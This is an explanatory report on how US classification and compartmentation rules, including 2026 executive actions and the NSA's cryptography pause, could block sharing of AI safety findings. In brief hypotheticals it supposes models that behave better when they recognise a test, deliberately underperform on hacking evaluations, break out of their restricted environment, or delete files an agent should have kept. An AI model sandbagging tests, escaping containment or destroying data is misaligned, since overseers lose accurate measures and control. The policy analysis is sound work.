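# Overclassification, compartmentation and the sharing of AI safety knowledge

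## What do classification and compartmentation mean, and what is AI safety knowledge?

When a government classifies information, it formally marks it as secret and sets legal limits on who may see it. Compartmentation divides secret information into parts, so that even people cleared to see secrets see only the parts their work requires. Governments use the two together to keep weapons designs, military plans and the names of informants from adversaries. These barriers also slow the sharing of information among people on the same side, including people who could have used or corrected it.

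Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Private companies do most of that work and publish some of what they learn about making models safe. If a government treated frontier AI as a military asset, it might classify it. Would safety findings then still reach the researchers able to check them and the developers who need them? If many would not, how much of the loss could the government offset by giving outside reviewers clearances, sharing sensitive findings with chosen recipients under agreed conditions, or declassifying early? There are also reasons to keep some safety findings secret, because they could also serve as instructions for attack.

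### Who may make information secret

Most of the American rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They still applied in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a statement by the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the system. An official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold:

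- the official has written authority to classify;
- the US government owns or controls the information, or produced it or had someone produce it;
- the information belongs to one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure;
- the official can reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

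For AI, the condition about ownership matters most. If a company finds a flaw in its own model using its own money and computers, the finding is private information, and the order gives officials no power over it unless the government gains control of it. But when a company works under a government contract or grant, an employee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

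The three levels differ only in how much harm to national security the official expects from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. No scale or formula defines these degrees of harm. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one in doubt about the level must choose the lower. Officials may not use secrecy to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, but this rule probably protects AI research less than it appears to. Research on how a language model represents concepts is fairly basic science, yet an official could decide that it is clearly related to national security if the armed forces use the model. Officials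 can also classify a compilation of harmless items when the items together reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

Original classification is the initial decision to make something secret, and only a limited number of officials can make it. Far more people do derivative classification. They paraphrase or summarise existing secrets in a new document, or apply a classification guide (an agency's written list of what is secret about a subject), and they carry over the markings. They need training but no authority to make original decisions. A document that draws on several secret sources takes the longest period of secrecy among them. One original decision can therefore keep information secret in many later documents whose writers never considered whether it was worth keeping secret. The Obama administration tried to limit this spread by having writers mark each portion of a document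 separately and, where practicable, move small amounts of secret material into an addendum so that the rest could circulate.

### Who may see a secret

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a given level. To see classified information, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. The Department of Defense's staff training, *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, lists the same three requirements and adds the advice to "weigh need-to-share against need-to-know".

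The Obama administration's order defines "need to know" more narrowly than everyday speech does. Somebody in the executive branch must determine that a person requires specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An outside scientist who is curious about a result, or even right that it needs checking, does not meet this test unless an agency wants the check. She also cannot get a clearance before she has a use for it, because agencies must establish a need for access before they start clearance procedures. Agencies can waive the need to know for historians and for former presidents, vice presidents and senior appointees, but not for technical critics. In an emergency, an agency head can disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible, but only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland.

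People who break these rules can be reprimanded, dismissed or prosecuted. In its 1997 report, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, better known as the Moynihan Commission after its chairman, counted sanctions as one of three pillars of secrecy. The other two were classification itself and the restriction of secrets to trustworthy people who need them.

A special access program places tighter limits on a specific class of information than its classification level normally requires. Without the President's authorisation, only six senior officials, including the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and their principal deputies can create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary criteria for access would not protect it. The number of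 people with access has to stay reasonably small. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head can deny access to everyone in the oversight office except its director.

Intelligence agencies also keep Sensitive Compartmented Information, which concerns or comes from intelligence sources, methods or analysis. Codewords identify the compartments, and most of these codewords were still secret when *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David, 2007) surveyed the system. The government declassified one of them, TALENT-KEYHOLE, in 1995. It covered imagery from certain overhead platforms. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance but no access to a compartment cannot read its contents and may have no way of learning that it exists.

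### Nuclear secrets and controlled unclassified information

Nuclear information follows a different law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress replaced in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the material that fuels weapons and reactors), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have since removed from the category. Ordinary information stays open until an official classifies it, but new information that fits this definition counts as secret from the moment it exists, until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it. Such information is usually called "born classified". Quist's *Security Classification of Information*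 applies the phrase to all atomic-energy information in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

The ownership condition does not apply either. Under the rules in the eCFR, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify nuclear information that a private person produced without any government contract. The decision must be in writing, neither official can delegate it, and the department must announce it publicly, though without details. Restricted Data also has no date on which it automatically becomes public.

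The nuclear rules protect safety information better than the general ones in some respects. The U.S. Code sets a policy of encouraging the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" on which scientific progress depends. The Energy Department presumes that basic science, including mathematics, is unclassified, and its officials may not withhold information "bearing solely on the physical environment or public or worker health and safety". Executive Order 13526 has no such clause among its prohibitions. The word "solely" limits the Energy Department's rule, which doesn't cover a safety finding that also reveals how a weapon works. A similar rule for AI would often have the same problem, because it is hard to describe a flaw in a model without describing the model. It would also need a new statute, since the definition of Restricted Data covers only nuclear matters.

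Much government information is sensitive but not secret. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government, or somebody acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict. Recipients do not need a clearance. The National Archives' *CUI Glossary* excludes information that a private body keeps in its own systems, unless it came from the government or arose from work for it, so a company's internal safety research is normally exempt. A notice of 2 September from ISOO (2026) requires agencies to set a date or event for lifting the controls on all CUI, and to resolve challenges to its status. An earlier notice from ISOO (2026), of 30 March, bars agency staff from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems that connect to the internet or other unaccredited environments.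 A civil servant therefore may not use an ordinary commercial chatbot to analyse a controlled safety finding.

### How a finding gets stuck

Overclassification means classifying information that does not need to be classified, or classifying information at a higher level or for longer than necessary. Compartmentation can leave too few cleared people with access to information that is rightly secret. Either problem alone can stop a safety finding from being shared.

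Suppose government testers discover that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. They mark the finding Secret, although it would give an adversary nothing useful, and put it on a network where cleared staff across several agencies can read it. The finding is not compartmented, but its classification alone keeps it from a university group that could look for the same fault in other models, because the group has no clearances.

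Now suppose that the model plans cyber operations and the testers' report describes a weakness an enemy could exploit, so Secret is the right marking. The agency holds the report inside a special access program. Another agency is about to deploy a model from the same developer with the same fault. Its safety engineers have Secret clearances, but they can't read the report because none of them is on the program's access list. They need to be added to the list. Removing the marking, as the university group needed, would also reveal the weakness to the enemy.

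### Five kinds of AI safety knowledge

AI safety knowledge consists of the findings, methods, test results and incident reports that help people make AI systems safer or judge how safe they are. It comes in five kinds, which are shared in different ways.

Training methods for alignment aim to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The companies that build frontier models do most of this work at full scale, while university groups try out ideas on smaller models. The main users of these methods are other developers, who learn them from papers, which often leave out the training data and exact settings, and from colleagues who join from competitors.

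Interpretability findings explain a model's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. A researcher might locate a pattern of activity that accompanies false answers, suppress it, and see whether the answers change. The work requires a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so people outside AI companies mostly study models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers share their results as papers and code. Alignment researchers use the findings to look for faults that do not show in a model's answers.

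An evaluation has a method (the test and its scoring) and a result (what a given model did), and either can be public without the other. Developers test their own models, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and non-profit groups such as METR test them too. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, and governments and customers use them to decide whether to trust it. Many results appear in model reports, which companies publish alongside new models. Outside testers get access by agreement, sometimes with limits on what they may publish. Executive Order 14409 encourages developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Anything government testers write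 in those 30 days is government information from the start. It also concerns the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems, so an official who wanted to classify it could use an existing category.

Incident reports record what went wrong with a model in use or in testing, such as an agent (a model that acts through software tools) deleting files it should have kept. Developers hold the fullest records, but users, security researchers and journalists also supply some. Regulators and competitors with similar models can use these reports, but they learn of incidents largely from company statements, mandatory notices and the press. Timing matters more for incident reports than for training methods, because a warning is much less useful to a competitor that has already released a model with the same fault.

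Safeguards against misuse include filters that screen requests and answers, training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and the monitoring of accounts. Developers build these safeguards and often pay specialists to attack them. They share the details less than any other safety knowledge, with good reason, because a precise account of how a filter fails also shows people how to get past it. Companies can publish the general design and share the specifics privately. The case for secrecy is strongest for this kind of knowledge. A method of extracting weapons instructions from a model, for example, would fit fairly easily into the existing classification category for weapons of mass destruction.

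Much of what researchers know is never written down, such as which experiments failed or which published result nobody could reproduce. That knowledge spreads when they change jobs or talk to former colleagues, and classification would severely restrict both. People who leave an agency may not take classified information with them, or direct that it be declassified so they can take it. This would apply to what they remember as well as to documents, because the Obama administration's definition of information includes "any knowledge that can be communicated".

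## How far does US government secrecy already reach into frontier AI?

By early December 2026 the US government had classified the tests it uses to measure how well AI models can attack computer systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, had asked AI companies to pause research into code-breaking. It was also considering whether the researchers should need security clearances. These measures all concern what a model could do for an attacker. Nobody has publicly identified an alignment or interpretability finding that the government has classified.

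### The classified tests in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing models and a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to them.

The tests measure "advanced cyber capabilities", which presumably include finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. They are also used to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The head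 of an intelligence agency therefore decides which commercial models the order covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model".

There are good reasons to keep such tests secret. If the questions were public, the answers could end up in a model's training data, and a high score would no longer prove ability. A developer that knew the threshold could aim to score just below it. Some tasks may also rely on unfixed software flaws. But secrecy prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests work. A test can understate what a model can do if the testers give it poor tools or too little time, and people who did not design the test are often the ones who notice.

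The order directs agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but it gives no criteria for what is appropriate, no deadline and no way to appeal a refusal. Few university researchers meet the conditions for reading a classified assessment, so most would depend on an agency to write an unclassified version. A developer might learn that its model had crossed the threshold but not which tasks the model had completed, which its engineers would need to know to design safeguards.

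Participating developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public release may come later still. Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements on this access protect the companies' trade secrets, but they may also limit what government testers can publish about a model's faults, even if the results are unclassified.

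Under its last clause, section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. Agencies keep any powers they have under other laws, however, and can still ask companies for more than the order requires. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or the legal basis, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials used legal powers or persuasion.

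### An unclassified framework that remains unpublished

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but that the White House would not disclose what the final version contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, although the framework itself is not.

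The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. The paper listed as unresolved which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety testing because Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from American companies. The Institute is one of the few government bodies able to check American test results independently, and it could check less if the framework barred or delayed foreign access.

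Classification would have been more orderly in one respect. An official who classifies a document must mark it with a level, a reason and instructions for declassification, and authorised holders can challenge the marking. No such rules apply to a document that the White House declines to publish. A smaller developer that was not shown the draft has no marking to challenge and may not know what the government will expect of its next model.

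### The cryptography case

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords unreadable to outsiders. In the second half of 2026, AI models became good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in cryptography. The AI companies and the US government kept the findings private for months.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the government. They have not published the dates of those reports, but VandeHei traced the private conversations back to the summer. By his account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much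 faster progress than expected on the mathematics. He reported that they had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

The NSA then asked the companies to stop their AI-powered cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story of 6 December, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused it in response. One source dated Anthropic's pause to October. Google's research came to a near standstill in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters's questions, so the details of the pauses rest on anonymous sources.

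The NSA apparently asked for more than a halt. According to a New York Times story summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. That would amount to compartmentation inside a private company, because colleagues outside the team could not see the work even though no official had classified it.

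On 2 December the NSA publicly told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It attributed the urgency partly to discoveries that leading AI companies had disclosed, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The agency did not identify the affected systems or describe the discoveries, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. In a separate statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

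Eight technology companies backed the warning the same day, after private briefings. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirming that the government or its partners had briefed his company: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Companies that run much of the internet therefore received confidential information before the public learned that a problem existed. The public warning included instructions for other organisations but few details about the reasons for them.

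Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their 5 December statement that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models, including those they use internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, and both companies expect to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

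A day later Reuters reported that the NSA was considering lasting rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit how customers could use commercial models to search for weaknesses. The NSA had shared these proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for private employees on secret contracts, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

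### Should the NSA control this research?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast on 6 December that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He described encryption as something of a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong, so his view does not necessarily apply to other AI research. His support carries some weight because he is accepting a restriction on his own company's work, but a company that depends on officials to review its models also has reasons to agree with them in public.

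VandeHei reported that intelligence officials also feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. AI companies are responsible for their own security, and a proof is much easier to copy than a weapon. The risk of theft supports keeping the methods secret while defenders replace vulnerable systems. It also gives some support to a pause, which would leave fewer results to steal.

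Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right over several years, but secrecy may still be useful over a much shorter period, because defenders need only enough time to replace the old cryptography. One of Reuters's sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If Chinese developers could repeat in January 2027 what American companies had done by October, they would do so before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to new cryptography. The lead could be longer or shorter, though, because general ability is a poor guide to when somebody will make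 a particular discovery.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award in 2012, distinguishes between disclosing findings and doing the research that produces them (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She welcomes coordination with security agencies and considers careful disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use. She opposes slowing research because people trust cryptographic methods only after many independent attempts to break them, and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. Her distinction is still useful because withholding a method denies help to attackers, whereas a research pause also stops defenders from learning which other systems are weak.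 Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, even though both had reportedly paused research themselves.

The proposed clearances could also exclude the people who know the work best, because US agencies normally grant clearances only to US citizens. According to one of Reuters's sources, the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and forbid them to see it. They would then be unable to correct mistakes in it. American AI companies, which employ experts from many countries, would have to seek exemptions or limit important research to American staff.

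*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro 2026) cites two older episodes. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held the keys, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it. Later the NSA secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, which the government withdrew after the Snowden disclosures of 2013. The parallel is loose, because in both cases the government was promoting cryptography that it could get around, whereas in December 2026 the NSA was urging everybody to adopt stronger cryptography. The second episode is more relevant to the proposed first look, because the NSA uses weaknesses in codes for espionage as well as warning people about them. Outsiders would have no way to know if it kept a finding for its own use.

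### How private AI research could become secret

Nobody has publicly identified a legal order behind the cryptography pause. The companies appear to have stopped because the NSA asked them to. A lasting rule that bound unwilling companies would need a legal basis, and there are four possibilities.

The simplest way for government secrecy to reach a company's work is through a government contract, which brings that work under the ordinary classification rules. The agency can also include secrecy terms in the contract from the start. But a company can refuse the contract, and research it funds itself stays outside those rules. A right to a first look would not by itself change this. The NSA could classify its own analysis of a company's finding, but not the company's original. In practice the two can become hard to separate, because if a cleared employee uses the contents of a classified assessment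 in an internal safety report, that report becomes classified too.

Invention secrecy applies even to people who have no government contract. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can inspect patent applications, and if one of them concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the applicant to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, the government can renew it repeatedly, and people who violate it can go to prison. In 1978 the NSA had such an order placed on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but officials withdrew it within months after protests. The procedure starts only when somebody files a patent application, whereas AI researchers usually publish safety findings as papers or keep them as trade secrets, and abstract mathematical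 results cannot be patented. Invention secrecy could therefore cover an occasional safety technique, but it would not reach most of the field.

Export controls restrict who may receive information. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends listed technology abroad, and it treats disclosure to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A strict rule could stop an American engineer from showing a result to a Canadian colleague in the same office. The Biden administration used this power in January 2025 to control the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Export controls leave Americans free to share information with one another, and the regulations generally exempt published information and fundamental research intended for publication. Controls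 on publication would also face constitutional objections. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that licensing the publication of encryption source code violated the First Amendment. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the courts settled the question.

Congress could go furthest by passing a statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Specified AI research would then be "born classified", as nuclear weapons information is, even without a contract, patent application or foreign recipient. Defining that research would be difficult. A method that makes a model better at following instructions may make it both safer and more useful to the military, and far more people work on AI outside government than worked on nuclear weapons in 1946. The courts might also resist. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to obtain an injunction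 stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court ruled on whether the government could lawfully use the Act to silence a private publisher.

### Proposals for a government-run project

A government that built frontier models itself, or through contractors, would not need most of these powers, because it would own or control the findings from the start. Several people and official bodies have proposed or predicted such a project.

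Ian Hogarth, a British investor who later chaired the UK government's AI taskforce, proposed an international version in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. Researchers would work on the most powerful systems in a highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, and trying to build such systems elsewhere would be illegal. Later that year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) In both plans, safety was the main reason for putting the work in one place.

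The best-known American discussions of a government-led AGI project focus on competition with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and that the leading researchers would work in the kind of secure rooms that agencies use for compartmented intelligence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The recommendation covered funding and contracting powers but didn't specify how much of the science would be secret. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against such a programme in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), partly because rivals would see it as a bid for dominance and might try to sabotage it.

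The US government runs no publicly known project to build the most capable general models. The nearest official programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared with the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to build AI models for science using federal data and the national laboratories' computers, and it provides for work with companies and universities. More recently, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force". VandeHei attributed the choice partly to the NSA's hidden role in AI safety. Putting an intelligence chief in charge gives the people who manage the country's most tightly held secrets more influence over AI policy, though it does not make the task force's subject secret.

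### Where cyber capability meets alignment

The tests, the threshold and the early access in Section 3 of the executive order all depend on how well a model could attack or defend computers. The cryptography pause and the proposed clearances concern code-breaking. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety (for example, alignment to human values) towards protecting AI systems from outside threats.

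The government's interest in alignment is clearest in National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump issued three days after the order. It requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing advanced AI, possibly through joint testing and research. Whether a model is steerable and controllable is largely an alignment question, and an agency that pays for research on it can classify the results under existing rules.

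Cyber tests can also produce alignment findings by accident. NSA testers might find, for example, that a model deliberately does badly on hacking tasks when it recognises a test, or that it breaks out of the restricted computer it is running on. Either finding would matter to every developer, including those whose models have no unusual cyber skills. But it would appear in an assessment produced by a classified process, and would be shared only if an official decided that was "appropriate". The cryptography findings came from ordinary safety evaluation, in which companies test what their models can do before release.

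No classified alignment finding is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. By December 2026, government testers had been able to use the new process for about four months, and the people best placed to disclose such a finding would be committing a crime if they did.

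## Why do governments classify more than they need to?

Under Executive Order 13526, officials are supposed to leave information unclassified when in doubt, but official inquiries have repeatedly found that they classify too much. If government AI testers picked up the same habit, they would classify many safety findings that would be no use to an adversary.

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, examined overclassification in its 1997 report. Congress had created the Commission in 1994 and given it two years to review how agencies grant security clearances and to find ways of classifying less, so that agencies could better protect the remaining secrets. President Clinton appointed four of the twelve members and the leaders of both parties in Congress appointed the other eight, according to Relyea's *Managing Secrecy* (1998).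 The members included Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican senator; John Podesta, a Clinton aide; and John Deutch, who was running the CIA when Clinton chose him. All twelve approved all 16 recommendations, so it is hard to attribute the findings to one party or to people with no inside experience of secrecy.

### Secrecy as regulation

The Commission treated secrecy as a form of government regulation. *Secrecy*, Moynihan's historical appendix to the report, explains that domestic regulations generally prescribe what citizens may do, while secrecy prescribes what they may know. But most regulators apply laws passed by Congress and publish their rules and rulings. American secrecy, except for nuclear information and intelligence sources and methods, rests on executive orders, which officials from the classifying agencies largely drafted in private. One official who had worked on such an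 order told Congress that the agencies had "no institutional advocates for reform".

Some overclassification may also be a substitute for punishing leakers, because the three pillars of secrecy (classification, restricted access and sanctions) affect one another. The Commission argued that if officials think leakers will go unpunished, they may compensate by classifying more information and tightening the rules on clearances.

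The Commission concluded that the system "neither protects nor releases national security information particularly well". Government and industry spent over $5.6 billion on protecting classified information in 1995. This figure excludes the CIA, which kept its costs secret, and more than half of the total is an industry-wide estimate based on 23 companies. It also excludes any harm to people who needed information and didn't get it, which the Commission considered almost impossible to measure.

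Some officials admitted to the Moynihan Commission that they classified information improperly because other agencies would then handle it with more care (discussed in its chapter *Rethinking Classification*). Agencies also restricted a good deal of unclassified information, but they used so many different markings that nobody could be sure how another agency would treat a document with an unfamiliar one. In 1971 a House subcommittee found 62 markings for sensitive unclassified information, and the Commission found more than 50 still in use. The Obama administration created controlled unclassified information in 2010 to replace these markings, but by late 2024 only half of the agencies had finished writing their policies for it.

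### The classifier's incentives

A government tester who reports a fault in an AI model could lose her clearance or her job if she leaves the report unmarked and it helps an adversary, but probably nothing will happen to her if she marks it Secret without good reason. Agencies can punish improper classification under the Obama administration's order, but enforcement has been weak. By 1997 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) had sent only one formal report of classification abuse to an agency in almost two decades. Most people who classified derivatively, by carrying over markings from earlier documents or guides, didn't have to put their names on the result then. They do now, but that requirement doesn't in itself penalise anyone for being too cautious.

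Officials also overclassify because following a guide or a habit takes less work than deciding whether information needs protection. When the Commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials." In the first half of the 1990s, 94 percent of classification was derivative, meaning that it followed an existing guide or classified source, and about three million people in government and industry could do it. A single entry in a guide could lead to thousands of decisions, and the Defense Department alone had more than 2,000 guides. Some contradicted each other or ignored what was already public. If a guide listed all weaknesses in frontier models as Secret, a tester would simply follow it.

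The habit is much older than the Commission. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA's Overclassification Practices Declassified* (2013), an internal CIA study from 1976, *Secrecy vs. Disclosure*, described offices that had no Confidential stamp. Officers there stamped papers Secret by reflex, and if they forgot, their secretaries did it for them.

Officials can also gain from secrecy. The Commission observed that they increase their power by controlling information, and that some welcome protection from outside scrutiny. The CIA study found that some offices published reports at the highest classification level to give them more status. One office routinely added codeword material so that it could use a faster printing press and avoid a delay of about a day.

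The people who lose from an unnecessary marking usually have no say in it. Outside researchers who could use the tester's report may not know it exists, so they can't ask for it. The rules also require the tester to consider only the damage that disclosure might do. The Commission recommended that classifiers also consider the public benefit of release and the cost of protection. The Navy already told its classifiers to weigh the advantages of leaving information open and to ask whether other countries knew it or could discover it. Executive Order 13526 still has no such test for the initial decision.

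### How excess secrecy weakens necessary secrets

The Commission had no doubt that some secrecy was essential. During the Second World War it kept Germany and Japan from learning about American codebreaking. From the 1950s it protected Lockheed's Skunk Works, which rapidly developed aircraft to gather intelligence on the Soviet Union. President Nixon's trip to China in 1972 also depended on secret diplomacy. In each case secrecy had a clear purpose. For example, an enemy who learns that his messages are being read will change his codes. The Commission added that most of the more recent wartime successes were still classified. Secrecy's failures are more likely to come out than its successes, so the public record probably makes it look worse than it is.

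Too much secrecy puts these benefits at risk. The Commission quoted Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". Agencies have to spread their guards, safes and investigators over trivial documents as well as important ones. More people need clearances to do ordinary work, so more people could leak secrets. Staff who see harmless papers stamped Secret take the stamp less seriously.

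The CIA study also reported that many officers thought Secret had lost much of its meaning, so some gave documents extra markings or found a way to put them into a codeword compartment. Overclassification can therefore lead to more compartmentation. If testers marked every flaw in a model Secret, they might move the dangerous ones into a compartment to set them apart, and fewer safety engineers could then read the findings that mattered most. The evidence for these effects is mostly insider testimony, and nobody seems to have measured them, but the CIA had little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own system in an internal study.

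### VENONA and President Truman

Moynihan's best-known example of secrecy that harmed the government itself was VENONA, an American project to decrypt Soviet intelligence cables. The Army started it in 1943 and made its first breakthrough by 1946. The cables revealed Soviet spies inside the US government. Moscow soon learned of the project from a spy in the Army's codebreaking agency, but the American public heard nothing about it until the 1980s. Moynihan believed that President Truman had not been told either, and that this was why Truman dismissed accusations of espionage as a Republican invention.

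Moynihan later obtained an FBI memo from October 1949 that seemed to prove it. Admiral Earl Stone, who had just taken charge of military codebreaking, wanted to inform Truman and the director of the CIA. General Carter Clarke strongly objected, and General Omar Bradley, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with Clarke. Bradley said he would take personal responsibility for informing the president if the contents demanded it. In his 1998 book, also called *Secrecy*, Moynihan concluded that Truman never knew, but the memo could not show what Bradley did afterwards.

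Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, disputed this conclusion in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology (1999). He had found FBI papers showing that in October 1950 the Bureau sent the White House a "carefully paraphrased" report that identified Harry Dexter White, a former senior Treasury official, as a Soviet spy. Michael Warner, the CIA's deputy historian, reviewed the evidence in *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000), published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. He accepted that the White House had almost certainly received VENONA material, but he found no trace of it in Truman's library and thought Truman himself was probably not informed.

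Jerrold and Leona Schecter argued in a 2002 book that Truman had known all along. By their account, Clarke told him in June 1945 and Truman replied that it sounded "like a fairy story". Robert Novak checked their sources for the Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* (2003). Their account depended almost entirely on one retired codebreaker, Oliver Kirby, who had never spoken to Truman. White House records confirm that Clarke and Truman met that June, but there are no notes of what they said.

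Moynihan's claim that Truman never knew is therefore unproven. If Warner is right, the White House received a conclusion without the evidence behind it. The FBI had been sending Truman allegations about White since 1945, and a paraphrase gave him little reason to believe this one more than the others. An AI developer would have a similar problem if the government told it that its model was dangerous but kept the tests secret. If the Schecters are right, Truman heard the truth and didn't believe it, so secrecy did not keep it from him.

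### How much is overclassified?

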